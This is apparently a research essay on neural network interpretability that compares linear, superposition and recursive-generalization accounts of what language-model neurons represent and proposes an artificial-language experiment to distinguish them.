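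The harder problem is deciding what counts as related. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, illustrates the idea with a neuron whose responses expand from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. After seeing what activates a neuron, a researcher could connect almost any two things with enough steps of this kind. According to Newsroom America (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

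DeepTech深科技 describes a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons in which AI agents used each neuron's description to write examples that should activate it and similar examples that should not. Among the descriptions that could be scored, 76 percent of the examples meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the others. This shows that many descriptions are accurate, but not that the neurons developed along the paths their descriptions suggest. To show that for a neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", researchers would have to see those responses appear in that order across successive checkpoints, and compare the path with one drawn between randomly paired concepts.

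### Where the predictions differ

| | Linear theory | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that share a neuron | No prediction | Any that are seldom active together | Related ones |
| Effect of greater width | None once there is a dimension for every distinction | More features, then less interference | Broad neurons split into narrower ones |
| Order during training | Strong distinctions first, usually the broad ones | Not worked out | A neuron spreads from a narrow case to related ones |

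The results on width fit parts of both later accounts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a single neuron for capitalised words split into several in larger models, as recursive generalization predicts. But they also found that some facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, which looks more like a rare feature gaining its own representation.

In Dravid and colleagues' version of the superposition account, features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features each dominate a neuron, so these neurons recur across separately trained models. The other features share neurons, in combinations that differ between models. This predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as models get larger while the rest remain less selective, and the researchers found this in both language and image models. However, a neuron with many related offshoots would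 also respond to varied text and score as unselective. If the offshoots differed between models, the neuron would not match any in other models either.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at once. Recursive generalization predicts this, but so does superposition, which works best for features that are rarely active together. Their neuron for the name "John" is more informative, because someone who studied only its inputs would wrongly conclude that it has unrelated jobs.

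The results on training are no clearer. Bayazit and colleagues saw a shift from word fragments to whole classes of nouns. This matches the narrow-to-broad order of recursive generalization, but the fragments and the classes belonged to different features rather than to one that grew. In Ge and colleagues' study, however, features for plural nouns came before more specialised ones for the words between subject and verb. The linear theory could explain either order, depending on how strong each pattern is in the training text, but neither study measured that strength.

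The two later accounts could also each be true of a different part of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would add too much noise. This distinction has some theoretical support in a proof, cited by Shi and colleagues, that for certain families of logical tasks a network needs more width to compute all the answers than to store them.

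### An experiment to tell them apart

Ordinary text is a poor test because related concepts also tend to occur together. An artificial language would let us control relatedness and co-occurrence separately. It could have 400 equally common nouns in 40 families of ten, with the families arranged in a ring. Every text would be one adjective, one noun and one verb, so no two nouns would occur together. Each family would share some adjectives, but no verbs, with its two neighbours on the ring, so that mistaking a family for its neighbour would harm the model's predictions as much as mistaking it for any other family. Each noun would take its family's verbs and one verb of its own.

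We would train small transformers with MLP layers of different widths, including some with fewer than 40 neurons, using several random seeds for each width. At each checkpoint, we would silence one neuron at a time and record the nouns whose verbs the model then predicted less well.

If narrow layers combine families arbitrarily, as superposition suggests, about 5 percent of the pairs of families that share a neuron should be neighbours, because each family has two neighbours among the 39 others. The pairs should also change from seed to seed. Under recursive generalization, nearly all of the pairs should be neighbours, and the same pairs should recur across seeds more often than they would by chance. As the layers get wider, neurons should split first by family and later by noun.

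The order of learning would test the linear theory against recursive generalization. We can calculate the strength of each distinction from the table of nouns and verbs before training starts. The families should be stronger patterns than single nouns, so under the linear theory the model learns to tell families apart before it learns any noun's own verb. Under recursive generalization, neurons grow offshoots, so many should matter for only one or two nouns at an early checkpoint and later for the rest of the family too.

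We would test the predicted phases by making some families rare and checking whether the narrowest models fail on those first. We would also repeat the pairing test on directions in the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, overlapping directions there should belong to arbitrary pairs of families, even if the neurons combine only neighbouring families.
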